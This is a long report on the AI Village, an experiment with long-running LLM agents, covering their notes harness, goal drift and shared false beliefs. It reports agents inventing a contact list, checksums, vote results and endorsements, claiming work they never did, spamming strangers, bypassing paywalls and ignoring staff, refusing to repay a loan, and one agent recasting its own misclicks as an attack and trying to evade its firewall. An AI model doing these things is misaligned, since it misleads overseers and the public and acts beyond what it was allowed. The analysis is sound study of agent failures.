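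The staff write some messages to address habits that recur from goal to goal. In October 2025, they let the agents choose their own goals for a week on two conditions, which AI Digest reproduces. The agents had to pick something that did not involve documents or spreadsheets and stop tracking supposed software bugs, most of which were their own misplaced clicks. Two weeks later, in the message that opened AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), the staff urged the agents to "focus on this goal exclusively".

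### How the notes work

The harness encourages the agent to consolidate after about 40 actions, such as clicks, commands or chat messages. It adds the new text to the end of the existing notes instead of replacing them.

Most consolidations therefore leave the older notes untouched. The harness prompts the agent to shorten the notes only when they exceed a certain length. The staff encourage the agent to keep as much as it can and require that the new version not be extremely short, so that the agent can't delete nearly everything at once. The agent can lose a fact from these notes only during these occasional rewrites, unlike with the summaries in the first Pokémon stream.

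When an agent rewrites its notes, it can keep an instruction but change the reason for it. During the 2026 fundraiser, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that agents on a social site for AIs were talking to themselves in circles, so it listed threads to avoid. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, found that when the agent compressed its notes, the list became a measure against "context collapse within the simulation". The list still kept the agent out of pointless threads, but the notes passed on to later sessions gave a much stranger reason for avoiding them.

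The staff also added a tool for searching the Village's history. An agent asks a question about a range of dates, and another model reads the full chat from that period and answers. This can recover details the agent left out of its notes, but the answer relies on the chat, where agents don't always describe their actions accurately.

Kozobarich finds that the agents write exhaustive records but rarely reread them, even now that they can search. They write guides for newcomers but don't point newcomers to them, and they rediscover lessons they have already written down. The agents in Karten and colleagues' Pokémon tests similarly neglected their stored notes. During the 2026 fundraiser, GPT-5.4 instead searched the history over and over to monitor the Village, which Tekofsky regards as a new kind of busywork.

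### What survives a change of goal

When the staff announce a new goal, they change the reminder in the prompt but not the notes. An agent keeps its accounts, its projects and its opinions about what works. Even a retired agent can return later with its notes intact.

Old projects can therefore take time away from the new goal. In the week of October 13, 2025, each agent was supposed to build a personal website. According to AI Digest's timeline, OpenAI's o3 also spent much of the week debugging a bot for NASA's astronomy picture of the day, apparently left over from the week when the agents chose their own goals. In August, when the agents were supposed to spend a week playing games, o3 spent the whole week looking for a spreadsheet in its browser history.

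The agents can also carry an approach from one goal to the next. Just before the 2026 fundraiser, they spent a week interacting with AIs outside the Village. They then sent most of their appeals for donations to other AIs, which were unlikely to have any money.

When an agent forgets something, it is often a means of pursuing its goal, such as its Twitter account. The prompt reminds the agent of the week's goal but not of the account. The agent keeps working with one fewer way to reach people and has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

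The recurring habits are harder to explain. o3 and GPT-5 neglected assigned goals to work on spreadsheets for weeks, while GPT-5.2 had not done so by the end of 2025. The habit could come from training, which would explain why two models from the same company shared it. It could also come from the agents' notes, since o3 and GPT-5 had built up months of notes about spreadsheets and GPT-5.2 was new to the Village. Tekofsky acknowledges that the Village can't show which explanation is right, because it had only one copy of each model and one set of notes per copy. Running a second copy of GPT-5 with empty notes would have been a simple test.

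### Projects that grew and an agent that stopped

In August 2025, the staff gave the agents a three-day holiday and asked them for ideas for using a new tool that would let agents request help from people in the physical world. The agents settled on asking people for a single photo each. By the next day, according to the model-written account in AI Digest's *Holiday*, they had expanded this into the Global Data Mosaic, in which people would also submit temperature, noise and air quality readings. Kozobarich lists further additions, including buried time capsules, a story chain across continents and a launch that would follow the sun through 24 time zones. The agents called each other's ideas brilliant as they added to them.

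Then o3 made an online form for the submissions and shared a link that only o3 could open. The agents tried four addresses that didn't work, and a person pasted the right one into the chat on the third day. Most of the agents then found they could not type in the form. They had announced a launch for August 20, but on August 18 the staff gave them a new goal. Meanwhile, Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried the new tool by asking someone to photograph their surroundings, and had received a picture of a garden.

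Kozobarich attributes this to the way tasks accumulated. A scavenger hunt needs locations, locations may need metadata, and metadata may need a dashboard, so each step made sense given the one before. Strictly speaking, the agents had not drifted from an assigned goal, since they were on holiday and could do as they liked.

The agents had similar trouble with assigned goals. In July 2025, they spent two weeks writing benchmark documents before the staff told them to take the tests. In September, they had to design and run an experiment on human subjects. They spent two weeks on planning, recruitment and technical problems, and collected 39 of the 126 responses they needed. Then they discovered that they had never implemented the conditions they were supposed to compare.

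The reminder in the prompt helped little here. It can keep an agent from forgetting that it is running an experiment, but the agent may still believe that writing another planning document is the best way to run it.

The political scientist Andy Hall got a similar result outside the Village, in an experiment that Kozobarich describes. Agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations, and it grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000. They spent more time debating the process than making policy, and they kept adding to the process after warning each other about getting bogged down in it.

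Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem. Its sessions had been brief and full of technical faults, and it kept vowing to get further on the next try. Even so, it stopped work with 80 minutes of the day left and started again only after several reminders. Kozobarich attributes both early stopping and endless preparation to open-ended goals, which give an agent no clear sign of when it has finished. That explanation fits an agent that declares a task complete too soon better than it fits Sonnet 4.5, which kept promising progress and so was apparently not treating the task as finished. Kozobarich also describes Sonnet 4.5's behavior as failure-avoidance, which is closer to what happened.

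The staff later automated the reminders, with mixed results. According to Claude Sonnet 5.5's summary in AI Digest's *Surprise‑Lab Mirror Proofs*, the system had sent more than 40 reminders in error by August 2026, many to agents that had a reason to wait. Binksmith then turned the system off.

### The fundraisers of 2025 and 2026

The agents have raised money for charity twice, about a year apart. The staff aimed to run the second fundraiser for about as many hours as the first, using the best models then available.

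| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Charities | Helen Keller International ($1,481) and Malaria Consortium ($503) | Doctors Without Borders |
| Total raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Could viewers join the chat? | Yes | No |
| Staff approval for contacting strangers | Not required | Required from mid-April |

In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the first donation page, ran a Twitter account and sent out a press release. The other agents spent much of their time on documents, progress trackers and reports, until the staff urged them to do something else. Viewers also easily distracted them by asking for games, cat videos and tutoring in Spanish.

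The 2026 agents were much more capable than the 2025 agents but raised about a quarter as much. Tekofsky mainly attributes this to viewers, who had been the main source of donations in 2025 and were less excited the second time. They could no longer talk to the agents in the chat, and a fundraiser run by AI was no longer new. The lower total is therefore poor evidence that the newer models were worse at pursuing a goal.

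How the agents spent their time is better evidence. They worried that people would not trust a campaign run by AI, so they adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians" and built ways for donors to check where the money went. Kozobarich judges that the agents put more effort into building and promoting these checks than into reaching donors. In one forum post, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) thanked the first three donors, then directed readers to a "machine-readable state packet". Claude Opus joined a small blogging site for agents, which had 37 writers, and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments.

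The staff's rules partly explain this. The agents were not free to write to strangers but could contact other AIs without permission, so AIs were the easiest audience to reach. Kozobarich accepts that outreach was difficult for the agents but thinks they had options they did not use. For example, GPT-5.4 wrongly assumed it could not open a YouTube channel and opened one only after a supporter told it that it could.

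Early in the campaign, the agents also thought they had beaten the previous year's total. They had seen a figure of $232 on one of the old fundraising pages and mistaken it for the total. According to the model-written summary in AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, Binksmith corrected them on April 14, when they had raised about $300. None of the campaign's lead agents had been in the Village in spring 2025, so the real total was not in their notes. They could probably have found it by searching the history, but they had little reason to search because they already had a plausible number. After the correction, they raised their target to more than $2,000 and made games, videos and a 29-page website. The campaign closed with 17 donors.

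### The thank-you emails of December 2025

On December 22, 2025, the staff asked the agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the agents got confirmation that the person appreciated it, according to the opening message, which AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) prints in full.

The agents sent thank-you emails to strangers. They developed a strict procedure for confirming each one, but it checked only that the email had been sent. An agent had to see Gmail's "Message sent" notice and find the email in its sent folder. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts of kindness. According to the page's model-written account, they had received one clearly positive reply, from a business that repairs cane chairs.

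The agents may have lost track of the condition, or they may have found it inconvenient. If the reminder in the prompt gave only the title of the goal, then after the first day the agents had only their notes to remind them of the condition. In their message, the staff also asked for as many acts as possible, which encouraged the agents to choose acts they could do quickly and count.

One recipient was Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, who posted a furious response. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs how Claude Opus 4.5 sent the message over four short computer sessions in about six minutes. In the first, it found Pike's address in the public record of a change to Go's code and typed it into a new email. It entered the subject in the second and the body in the third, then checked and sent the email in the fourth.

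Each time a session ended too soon, Opus wrote a status report listing what it had done and what remained, including the number of emails in its sent folder. In the next session, it resumed from that point. It kept working toward something the recipient did not want, then began looking for the next person to thank. This is a good example of an agent continuing a task through interruptions, but it is not a full test of the agent's notes, because the harness may not have cleared its context between sessions.

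On Christmas Day, Opus found a complaint from the programmer Dan Abramov, who asked it to tell the whole Village that spamming people is not kind. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, had replied only "Stop." The next day the staff told the agents not to send unsolicited emails and added this rule to the prompt. The agents stopped and wrote a guide to kindness based on consent. They also built a form for people to request help and waited for the staff to approve it.

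Willison objected that nobody reviewed the emails before they went out. In the autumn, the Village's Claude agents had already written about 300 emails to charities and game journalists, many with false claims and most to addresses they had invented. Binksmith replied that the staff probably should have changed the prompt then. Willison at first thought an instruction was a weaker remedy than taking away the email accounts. He then realized that an agent with internet access could register a new account, so some instruction would be necessary anyway.

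In April 2026, the staff introduced a tool for requesting approval. Before contacting a real person or posting on a website meant for people, an agent must submit the recipient and the text. The staff had found that agents overestimate or ignore how much value a message has for its recipient, so they approve only messages that would provide substantial value. Agents can still reply without approval to anyone who writes to them first. The tool provides the review that Willison wanted, as long as the agents use it.

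### Four months with individual goals

From July 6 to November 6, 2026, each agent had its own goal, assigned by the staff. There were 22 agents at the start. This was by far the longest the Village had gone without a change of goal, so it is the Village's best test of whether an agent can keep one purpose for months. A model again wrote AI Digest's account of the period, but the account quotes many of the agents' messages.

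Several agents replaced a broad goal with a number and then increased that number. Two of them produced more than anyone was likely to read. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working on animal welfare, finished with a website of 122,729 pages. GLM-5.2, which was supposed to improve the wellbeing of AIs, compiled an atlas of more than 81,000 "patterns".

DeepSeek-V3.2 had the goal of building relationships with agents outside the Village. It gave itself points for the quality of each relationship, and continued after other agents warned it against scoring people. AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* reports that for about a week, it deliberately congratulated almost no one to protect one of its percentages. It eventually recognized that protecting the percentage conflicted with its goal of building relationships.

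On August 12, Binksmith asked every agent to check whether its work was serving its goal. Many corrected themselves, but the effect was limited. Shortly after the request, GLM-5.2 started the project that became its atlas, and DeepSeek-V3.2's week of skipped congratulations appears to have come in the autumn.

Claude Opus 5 also tried to increase a running total, with better results. It began with word puzzles, and a staff member moved it to mathematics in July. By November it had disproved about 480 conjectures. Each disproof is a result in its own right, and other agents could rerun the program that checked it. They often found mistakes, and Opus 5 retracted 15 of its claims. An agent trying to increase a total is less likely to lose sight of its original aim if others can check every item counted.

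Opus 5 kept the same goal for months but lost track of individual results. In October, it reported that a duplicate-checking program had saved it from repeating work for the 46th time, because it had already disproved the two conjectures at the top of its queue. Another time, it ignored a warning in its own notes to trust an earlier exhaustive test over its hunches. The duplicate check was more reliable than the warning because it ran whether or not Opus 5 remembered that it might be repeating itself.

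Staff messages did not always work either. In November, a staff member offered Gemini 3.1 Pro a week off from Twitter, where its posts had become repetitive. It agreed, then spent the rest of the day publishing hundreds of chapters on the same theme elsewhere. Another staff member asked Kimi K3 several times to stop getting around websites' paywalls and received no visible reply.

### Whether the harness causes the failures

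The Village's harness clears the agents' context often and makes them work mostly through a screen, so it could have caused some of these failures. The staff tried a second Claude Opus 4.5 in a harness based on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and the two copies seemed about equally competent, which is evidence against the harness as a general explanation. But the staff did not compare how often each copy drifted from its goals. Both copies also received the same goals and worked among the same agents, so the trial can't rule out causes elsewhere in the Village.

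When the staff gave a single agent one of the Village's goals, it was typically about as effective as the group. But other agents can make things worse, as when the whole Village spent hours on a contact list that did not exist.

Newer models also did better in broadly the same setup. Tekofsky reports that agents from early 2025 often became distracted within minutes or hours, while those from late 2025 stayed on task longer. In a week spent building a virtual museum, Claude Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 8. The newer agents still became less effective once they had finished the most obvious tasks. The harness also changed during the year, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the models.

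The transcripts could help settle some of this. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* contains about 165,000 memory entries, 1.14 million turns of computer use, and a dated log of changes to the harness. A researcher could look up when an agent last mentioned its Twitter account in its notes, and whether it dropped the account from them during a forced rewrite. The dataset's guide warns that agents misreport what they did, and that the models writing the daily summaries had no access to the contents of the computer sessions. The summaries of the 2026 goals therefore need checking against the logs.

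Few people have done this kind of work so far. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* lists a guest post on Gemini 2.5 Pro and offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for further analyses. One of the agents, Claude Fable 5.1, also wrote a 45-page paper about the Village as its individual goal. But the transcripts come from a single history, so they can show when a note disappeared but not what the agent would have done if it had kept the note. *AI Village*, from the research program MATS, invites participants to run experimental versions of the Village, where they could give the same agent different notes and compare what it does.

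## The contact list that never existed and other shared false records

Agents in the AI Village report to each other in the group chat and copy much of what they read there into their notes, so one agent's false note can end up in everyone's. In June 2025, all four agents spent more than eight hours looking for a list of 93 contacts that one of them had made up.

### The search for the list

On May 15, 2025, the staff gave the agents a goal they had chosen themselves, to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. o3 took charge of finding a venue. According to AI Village's recap, *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, o3 worked from a budget it had invented and claimed to have a phone. The staff eventually asked the agents to stop looking for a venue and pick a park.

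o3 then mentioned a mailing list of 93 people, for no reason the staff could see, and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story. The agents now had a file with the right name but no contacts in it. All four tried to recover the contacts for four days, although viewers told them repeatedly that the list had never existed.

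During the search, o3 reported SHA-256 checksums for files that were not there, according to the model-written summary in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so an agent that reports one appears to have had the file. To show that the checksums were invented, another agent would have had to ask for the files and repeat the calculation. o3 often used checksums as evidence, and AI Digest's *o3* describes it attaching them to bundles of files in a later project.

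The agents also tried to rebuild the list. Claude Opus 4 searched its mailbox for addresses and produced a list of the agents and the staff's helpdesk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added three venues, and o3 added some local media outlets.

On June 13, Binksmith told the agents "categorically" that they were wrong to think their sign-up form had received responses that were then lost. He thought that one of them had hallucinated this and that "you all recorded it to your memory". His message does not mention the number 93, so the agents' story may have changed by then from a missing mailing list to missing sign-ups. The agents accepted that the list had never existed. Three days later, according to the model-written summary, Opus 4 opened the real form and found eight sign-ups.

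The date of the correction is firm because AI Digest quotes the message, but the start of the episode is less certain. The model-written summary dates the search to June 3, a week before the staff ended the hunt for venues, while the staff's recap places it after the hunt ended. The recap fits better because four working days starting on June 10 end on June 13 and, at two hours a day, add up to the eight hours that Tekofsky says the list took.

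In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo describes reading the story aloud at the event on June 18. The correction had ended the search for the contact list, but o3 was still inventing things. Schiavo reports that it kept insisting it could call her, and at one point claimed that it had a cell phone and was named Olivia Zhao.

### How a guess becomes a shared fact

Nobody has traced why o3 first mentioned the list, but it may have begun as a placeholder. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes asking agents with empty notes to open a Twitter account. When o3 got stuck, it made up a username and password. She searched the Village's records and found that o3 invented such data far more often than the other agents and later forgot that it was invented. An agent can write "93 contacts" to fill a gap in a plan and, after its context is cleared, treat the number as fact.

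Agents can recover the doubt most easily early on. Kozobarich observes that within a session, they often notice a mismatch and check their action log. After several summaries, only the conclusion is left.

Other agents then repeat it. The staff say that the agents working with o3 tended to take its claims at face value and write them into their own notes. An agent that doubts the list can now find it in four sets of notes, which looks like strong confirmation but is not. The standard rule for updating odds shows why:

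new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the list exists ÷ chance of the evidence if it does not)

Suppose an agent starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the list exists, and that a note about it is nine times as likely if the list exists as if it doesn't. One note raises the odds to 9 to 4, or about 69 percent. Four independent notes would raise them to 6,561 to 4, or more than 99.9 percent. But if three agents copied the first note, their copies add no evidence and the probability should stay at 69 percent.

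The failed searches should have lowered the agents' confidence that the list existed. If each thorough search had an 80 percent chance of finding a real list, four independent failures would multiply the odds that it existed by 0.2 four times, leaving a probability of about 0.4 percent. Instead, the agents became more confident, because each failed search produced more messages and notes about the list, which made it look more like something real that they had lost. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a similar problem in Pokémon, where it kept returning to the places its notes mentioned most.

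In the same weeks, Gemini 2.5 Pro made artwork for the story, emailed some of it to the others, got no response and forgot about it. The staff do not know why the agents remembered the imaginary list but forgot the artwork. Possibly it was because all four agents kept writing about the list, while nobody discussed the artwork.

A false belief can also change how agents later describe its correction. Kozobarich writes that the agents once hallucinated a document, searched for it, and thought people were gaslighting them by saying it did not exist. They treated the logs of their search as evidence that the document was real. She quotes a history of the Village written by a copy of Claude Opus 4.5, which describes this as a "formative moment" when the agents' "shared reality could be denied by those in authority". According to that history, the agents chose to trust their collective experience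 over the official account.

This is probably the contact list, although Kozobarich does not name the document and says the search took a day. If so, the history's ending is wrong, because the agents eventually accepted that there was no list. Opus 4.5 must have relied on what others had written, since Anthropic released it five months after the event. An agent that reads this history could learn to distrust the staff's next correction.

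### The Heifer endorsement

In autumn 2025, when the goal was to reduce global poverty, Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool to help people check which benefits they could claim. The Claude agents emailed charities about it, and only Heifer International replied, with separate rejections to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kozobarich thinks the reply was probably automated.

Opus 4.1 understood its rejection, but Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer must have read and reviewed the tool because it refused politely. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof". The agents then made this claim a standard part of their outreach.

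The claim grew as they sent more emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, then that Heifer had tested its loading speed, although o3 had run that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed that Heifer had fully adopted it. Opus 4.1 eventually told charities that Heifer was deploying the tool globally, and one email included the claim that it was checking the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

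In the interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky compares this to the agents playing a game of telephone with themselves. Each email starts from a summary of the previous ones and goes slightly further, and no one outside checks it. Few of the emails reached a person, so a charity was unlikely to write back to object.

But poor notes don't fully explain the claim. Opus 4.1's notes, which were in every prompt, recorded both the rejection and the "social proof". Tekofsky calls this doublethink. The Claude agents also exaggerated when they promoted a word game, though no false report from Sonnet 4.5 had misled them. Most of them were accurate at first but started inventing things after five to ten emails. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were already using the game in class, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials. The model's habits when writing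 promotional emails were probably part of the cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only seven emails, but they were accurate.

### Corrections that did not reach the notes

In March 2026, the staff had the agents build a role-playing game together while some of them tried to sabotage it. Under the rules in AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!*, each agent secretly rolled a die every morning. An agent that rolled a one had to hide references to eggs in the game's code, and the others could vote suspects out for the rest of the day.

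The Opus 4.5 copy in the Claude Code harness had a technical failure, and the other agents voted it out. The next day, a staff member confirmed that the fault had been real. The agents acknowledged this but decided their vote should stand. One of them later wrote in its notes that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

The contact list lasted because agents did not believe a correction. Here they had accepted the correction, but the note left it out, so an agent reading the note months later would see an accusation of dishonesty and no sign that the staff had settled the matter.

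Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 became convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur and thought it had found the word "egg" encoded in the spacing of GPT-5's code. Every other agent went along with this and voted GPT-5 out, though it was never a saboteur. The game rewarded suspicion, which may partly explain the mistake.

Newer models made a similar mistake outside any game in August 2026. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by floomf2653, reconstructs the episode from the recordings. Claude Opus 4.6 had borrowed play money on a prediction-market site and planned to sell some of its bets to repay the loan. Then someone broke into its account. GLM-5.2, whose goal was the wellbeing of AIs, began treating requests for repayment as attacks and warned the others of a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". Half an hour later, Opus 4.6 changed a line in its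 notes from ignoring all spam to ignoring all pressure from the "loan campaign". The next day it refused to repay the loan, even if someone else gave it the money.

On the same day, Opus 4.5 found an earlier message in which it had passed on a request for repayment. The message contradicted the story in the agents' notes so sharply that Opus 4.5 concluded someone had impersonated it, and GLM-5.2 accepted this as another attack. floomf2653 thinks Opus 4.6 probably changed its mind about the loan when the note was rewritten. The timing fits, but Opus 4.6 also said that paying would ruin its balance and conflict with its assigned goal, so it might have refused anyway.

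### Reports of finished work

Agents also report work they have not done, and other agents may build on those reports. Claude 3.7 Sonnet said it had sent promotional emails and set up an Instagram page for its online store, until a fan wrote to point out that it had done neither. Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests after doing only a fraction of them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this often enough to start counting. On November 27, 2025, it announced its fourth "false completion" of the day after it set out to answer a reader's comment on its blog and could not find the comment. But this time the original report was accurate. Opus 4.5 had told the group that it had answered a comment on Opus 4.5's blog, and Sonnet 4.5 had confused the two blogs.

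Opus 4.5 then checked, misread the page and decided that it had imagined its reply. It posted a second reply and published an essay about its supposed hallucination. A reader then pointed out that both replies were there. Sonnet 4.5's warning was reasonable given its record that day, but the warning led a more capable agent to replace a true belief with a false one. The agents needed to look at the right page, and being more suspicious did not help them do that.

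Agents working alone also make false reports. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on tasks that the researchers had made partly impossible, for example by breaking a tool or asking for a file that the agent could not download. All of them sometimes guessed, simulated a result or switched to another source without saying so. Several created a file themselves, much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done with the mailing list. In the Village, such a file can mislead the other agents as well as the person who asked for it.

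### An experiment on groups

*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a group of agents can persuade a model to abandon a correct answer. The paper named the problem after the Mandela effect, in which many people share a false memory, such as remembering that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s.

The researchers gave 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after a discussion in which other agents argued for a plausible wrong answer. In some discussions, the other agents had no particular roles. In others, five agents had scripted parts: one proposed the wrong answer, one added invented details, one agreed, one posed as an expert, and one expressed doubts before being persuaded. The model answered either immediately or later, when it could see only a short summary of the discussion.

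The main measure is the share of correct answers that the discussion overturned:

σ = questions right alone but wrong after the discussion ÷ questions right alone

| Model | Errors when alone | σ, no roles, immediate | σ, no roles, from summary | σ, scripted roles, immediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18% | 27% | 3% | 31% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20% | 15% | 11% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 40% | 34% | 49% |
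| GPT-4o | 26% | 46% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 45% | 62% | 85% | 99% |

Every model gave up some correct answers, and most gave up more when the other agents played scripted roles. In tests on GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, even one misleading agent had a large effect, with σ at about 37 percent. It leveled off at about 56 percent with seven.

The results give less support to the idea that summaries turn a falsehood into a firm belief. In discussions without roles, σ fell for 12 of the 13 models when they had only the summary. Llama 3.1-8B was the exception. (The table leaves out summaries of the scripted discussions because the published figures conflict. For GPT-5, Xu and colleagues report a σ of 1.67 percent and an error rate of 39 percent, but with so low a σ the error rate could not exceed about 19 percent.)

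The experiment had only one round of summarizing, while a Village agent's notes can go through many. The models in the experiment could also check the group's answer against what they had learned in training. A Village agent could not have learned in training whether o3 had a mailing list, so it had less reason to doubt that the list existed. But it could look for the list, while the models in the experiment had no way to search for the answer.

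Prompting GPT-4o to settle on its own answer first and to demand reasons for changing it cut its σ from 46 to 18 percent in discussions without roles. Training was riskier. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1-8B only to resist misleading groups, its σ in scripted discussions fell from 99 to 18 percent, but it abandoned 38.5 percent of its correct answers when the group was right. Adding examples of helpful advice to the training reduced this to 1.1 percent and kept most of the resistance. An agent trained only to resist misleading groups might have ignored Binksmith's correction as well as o3's list.

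### Whether the agents were lying

To lie, a speaker usually has to believe a statement is false and want someone else to believe it. Most of the agents' false statements about the list do not seem to meet this test. The agents spent four days of a short campaign searching for the list, which would make little sense if they knew it did not exist. Tekofsky says that o3 "fooled itself" about its placeholders.

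Some statements look worse. When viewers asked o3 for the results of a vote on whether it should remain leader, it made up results in its own favor without checking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found that nine of the 13 votes were against o3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also invented user numbers for the word game. In its reasoning, it wrote that such figures would "demonstrate relevance", but it never considered whether they were true.

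In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky wrote that the staff had not noticed any "smoking gun" cases, in which an agent stated an intention to lie and then did so. The staff then reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about one per 1,700 summaries, in which an agent said it would fabricate something, such as a web address or an action it had not taken, and then did.

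So agents in the Village do sometimes fabricate things deliberately, but the count does not show how common lying is. The staff searched summaries, which may omit an intention that appeared in the full reasoning, and an agent can mislead someone without stating any intention. Some of the 64 cases may also have been placeholders that the agent did not yet mean to pass off as real. For false statements outside those cases, a further test could be whether the transcripts show the agent relying on the claim when it had nobody to impress, as the agents did with the contact list. If they had believed that Heifer was deploying their tool worldwide, they would have had good reason to ask Heifer how it was going.

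## Gemini 2.5 Pro in the AI Village

Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the Village for both the contact list and the Heifer endorsement, which were false beliefs about one thing each. It gradually adopted a much broader false belief, that something was attacking its computer. Such a belief gives an agent a reason to neglect any goal, whereas believing in a missing mailing list wastes time only while the agent needs the list. The belief can also carry over from one goal to the next, because agents in the Village keep their notes when the goal changes.

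Gemini 2.5 Pro joined the AI Village on April 24, 2025. According to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, by late November 2026 it had been active for 2,038 hours and had taken 358,414 actions on its computer. If it consolidated about once every 40 actions, it would have added to its notes roughly 9,000 times.

### From misclicks to named failures

The first crisis came in the summer of 2025, when the agents were competing to sell merchandise. The staff had Gemini 2.5 Pro write about the contest in *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, which they introduced as its experience of "what seemed like an AI mental health crisis". Gemini wrote of "catastrophic system failures". The same year, it published a "Plea for Help from a Trapped AI". According to *Saving Gemini*, a July 2026 post by AI Village staff, they responded by fixing its computer and talking with it until it felt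 better. The repair suggests that at least some of its complaints were about a real fault in the computer.

*The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (Kozobarich and Horwitz, February 2026) describes a simpler cause for other complaints. The agent tried to click a chat icon that did not exist and opened the calculator instead, which became the "chat-to-calculator bug". It also imagined receiving messages through the missing icon, while using the real chat to tell the other agents that it could not reach them.

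The agent named its problems, such as "Schrodinger's Repository" and "The Seven Layers of Validation Hell", and blamed them on "systemic hostility". It once led the other agents in a week of debugging, during which they recorded 26 bugs. Naming the problems may have made its guesses about them more likely to stay in its notes. The agent can easily drop a remark that a button is broken, or that it may have missed the button, when it rewrites its notes, but a named failure looks established, and the agent can record its next misclick under the same name.

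When Binksmith explained that the problems were mainly user error, the agent accepted the explanation. In its memory, it called the event "The Day 252 Operational Reset: The Great Misinterpretation" and described the failures it had named as "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes". Day 252 was December 9, 2025, by the Village's count.

The agent's notes therefore contained the correction, but the agent kept blaming its surroundings. On the last day of a chess tournament, it reported "game-breaking bugs" to the staff, who suggested it do its best with workarounds. It called their behavior "deeply disappointing", quit, and took on the role of tournament historian.

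### From faults to attacks

By May 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro was describing technical faults as attacks. On May 25, the staff gave the agents a day to improve their memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a "Filesystem Write Revocation attack" and said it was "completely blocked from making progress". According to the model-written summary in AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), the cause was "almost certainly" a regular disk issue. This is only a judgment, but full or faulty disks cause failed writes far more often than intruders do.

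Blaming attacks instead of bugs made the agent's belief harder to disprove. If a program later worked, the agent could take this as a sign that it had outwitted the adversary rather than as evidence that the program was working. In June, the agent searched the web for "iptables gui frontend", a tool for changing its firewall, and got ordinary results. It concluded that the adversary's filter was "clearly keyword-based" and that it had found a way around the filter.

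By then Gemini 2.5 Pro was doing little work on the staff's goals. The other agents were playing old text adventures, and it was supposed to play *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. According to the jokey, model-written account in AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), it officially played zero times in a week and documented "systemic hostile attacks" 58 times. It also wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" with "irrefutable proof" of an intelligent adversary, and built a simulation that let other people experience the attacks. To publish the manifesto, it tried to install Hyphanet, a censorship-resistant peer-to-peer network, and interpreted its trouble with the installation as a "Total System Lockdown".

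### The argument about compounding misalignment

AI Digest lists a guest post that presents Gemini 2.5 Pro's history as a case of "compounding misalignment". AI Digest's staff discuss the same idea in *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* (2026), which compares the Village with a group of OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. They call Gemini 2.5 Pro one of their most notable examples of goal drift, a gradual move away from the assigned goal. They say that it fell into despair in 2025 and an "adjacent beleaguered state" in 2026, and that, according to deeper analysis, the despair pushed it into misalignment.

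The word "misalignment" fits better here than it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's deliberate blackouts in Pokémon, because Claude was still trying to reach the next city. Gemini had put its assigned game aside for a manifesto that nobody had asked for, and it wanted to dismantle a firewall. Its errors also compounded. It recorded its misclicks as bugs, took the list of bugs as evidence of hostility, and then blamed that hostility for the next misclick.

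Despair is a more doubtful cause. The staff suspect that impossible tasks can drive agents to desperate measures, and that Village agents usually avoid this because nobody rewards them for success. They treat Gemini 2.5 Pro as an exception because it struggles with easy and hard tasks alike, and so seems to find being a long-running agent impossible in itself. This fits its history, but the false belief alone would lead to much the same behavior, since an agent that thinks its computer is under attack has good reason to deal with the attack first.

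### The nine-minute recovery

On June 22, 2026, Tekofsky gave the whole Village the goal of helping Gemini 2.5 Pro, and fifteen agents turned up. Her message told the other agents to stay true to what they thought was "logical and real" and gave them an address from which they could control Gemini's computer when it asked for help.

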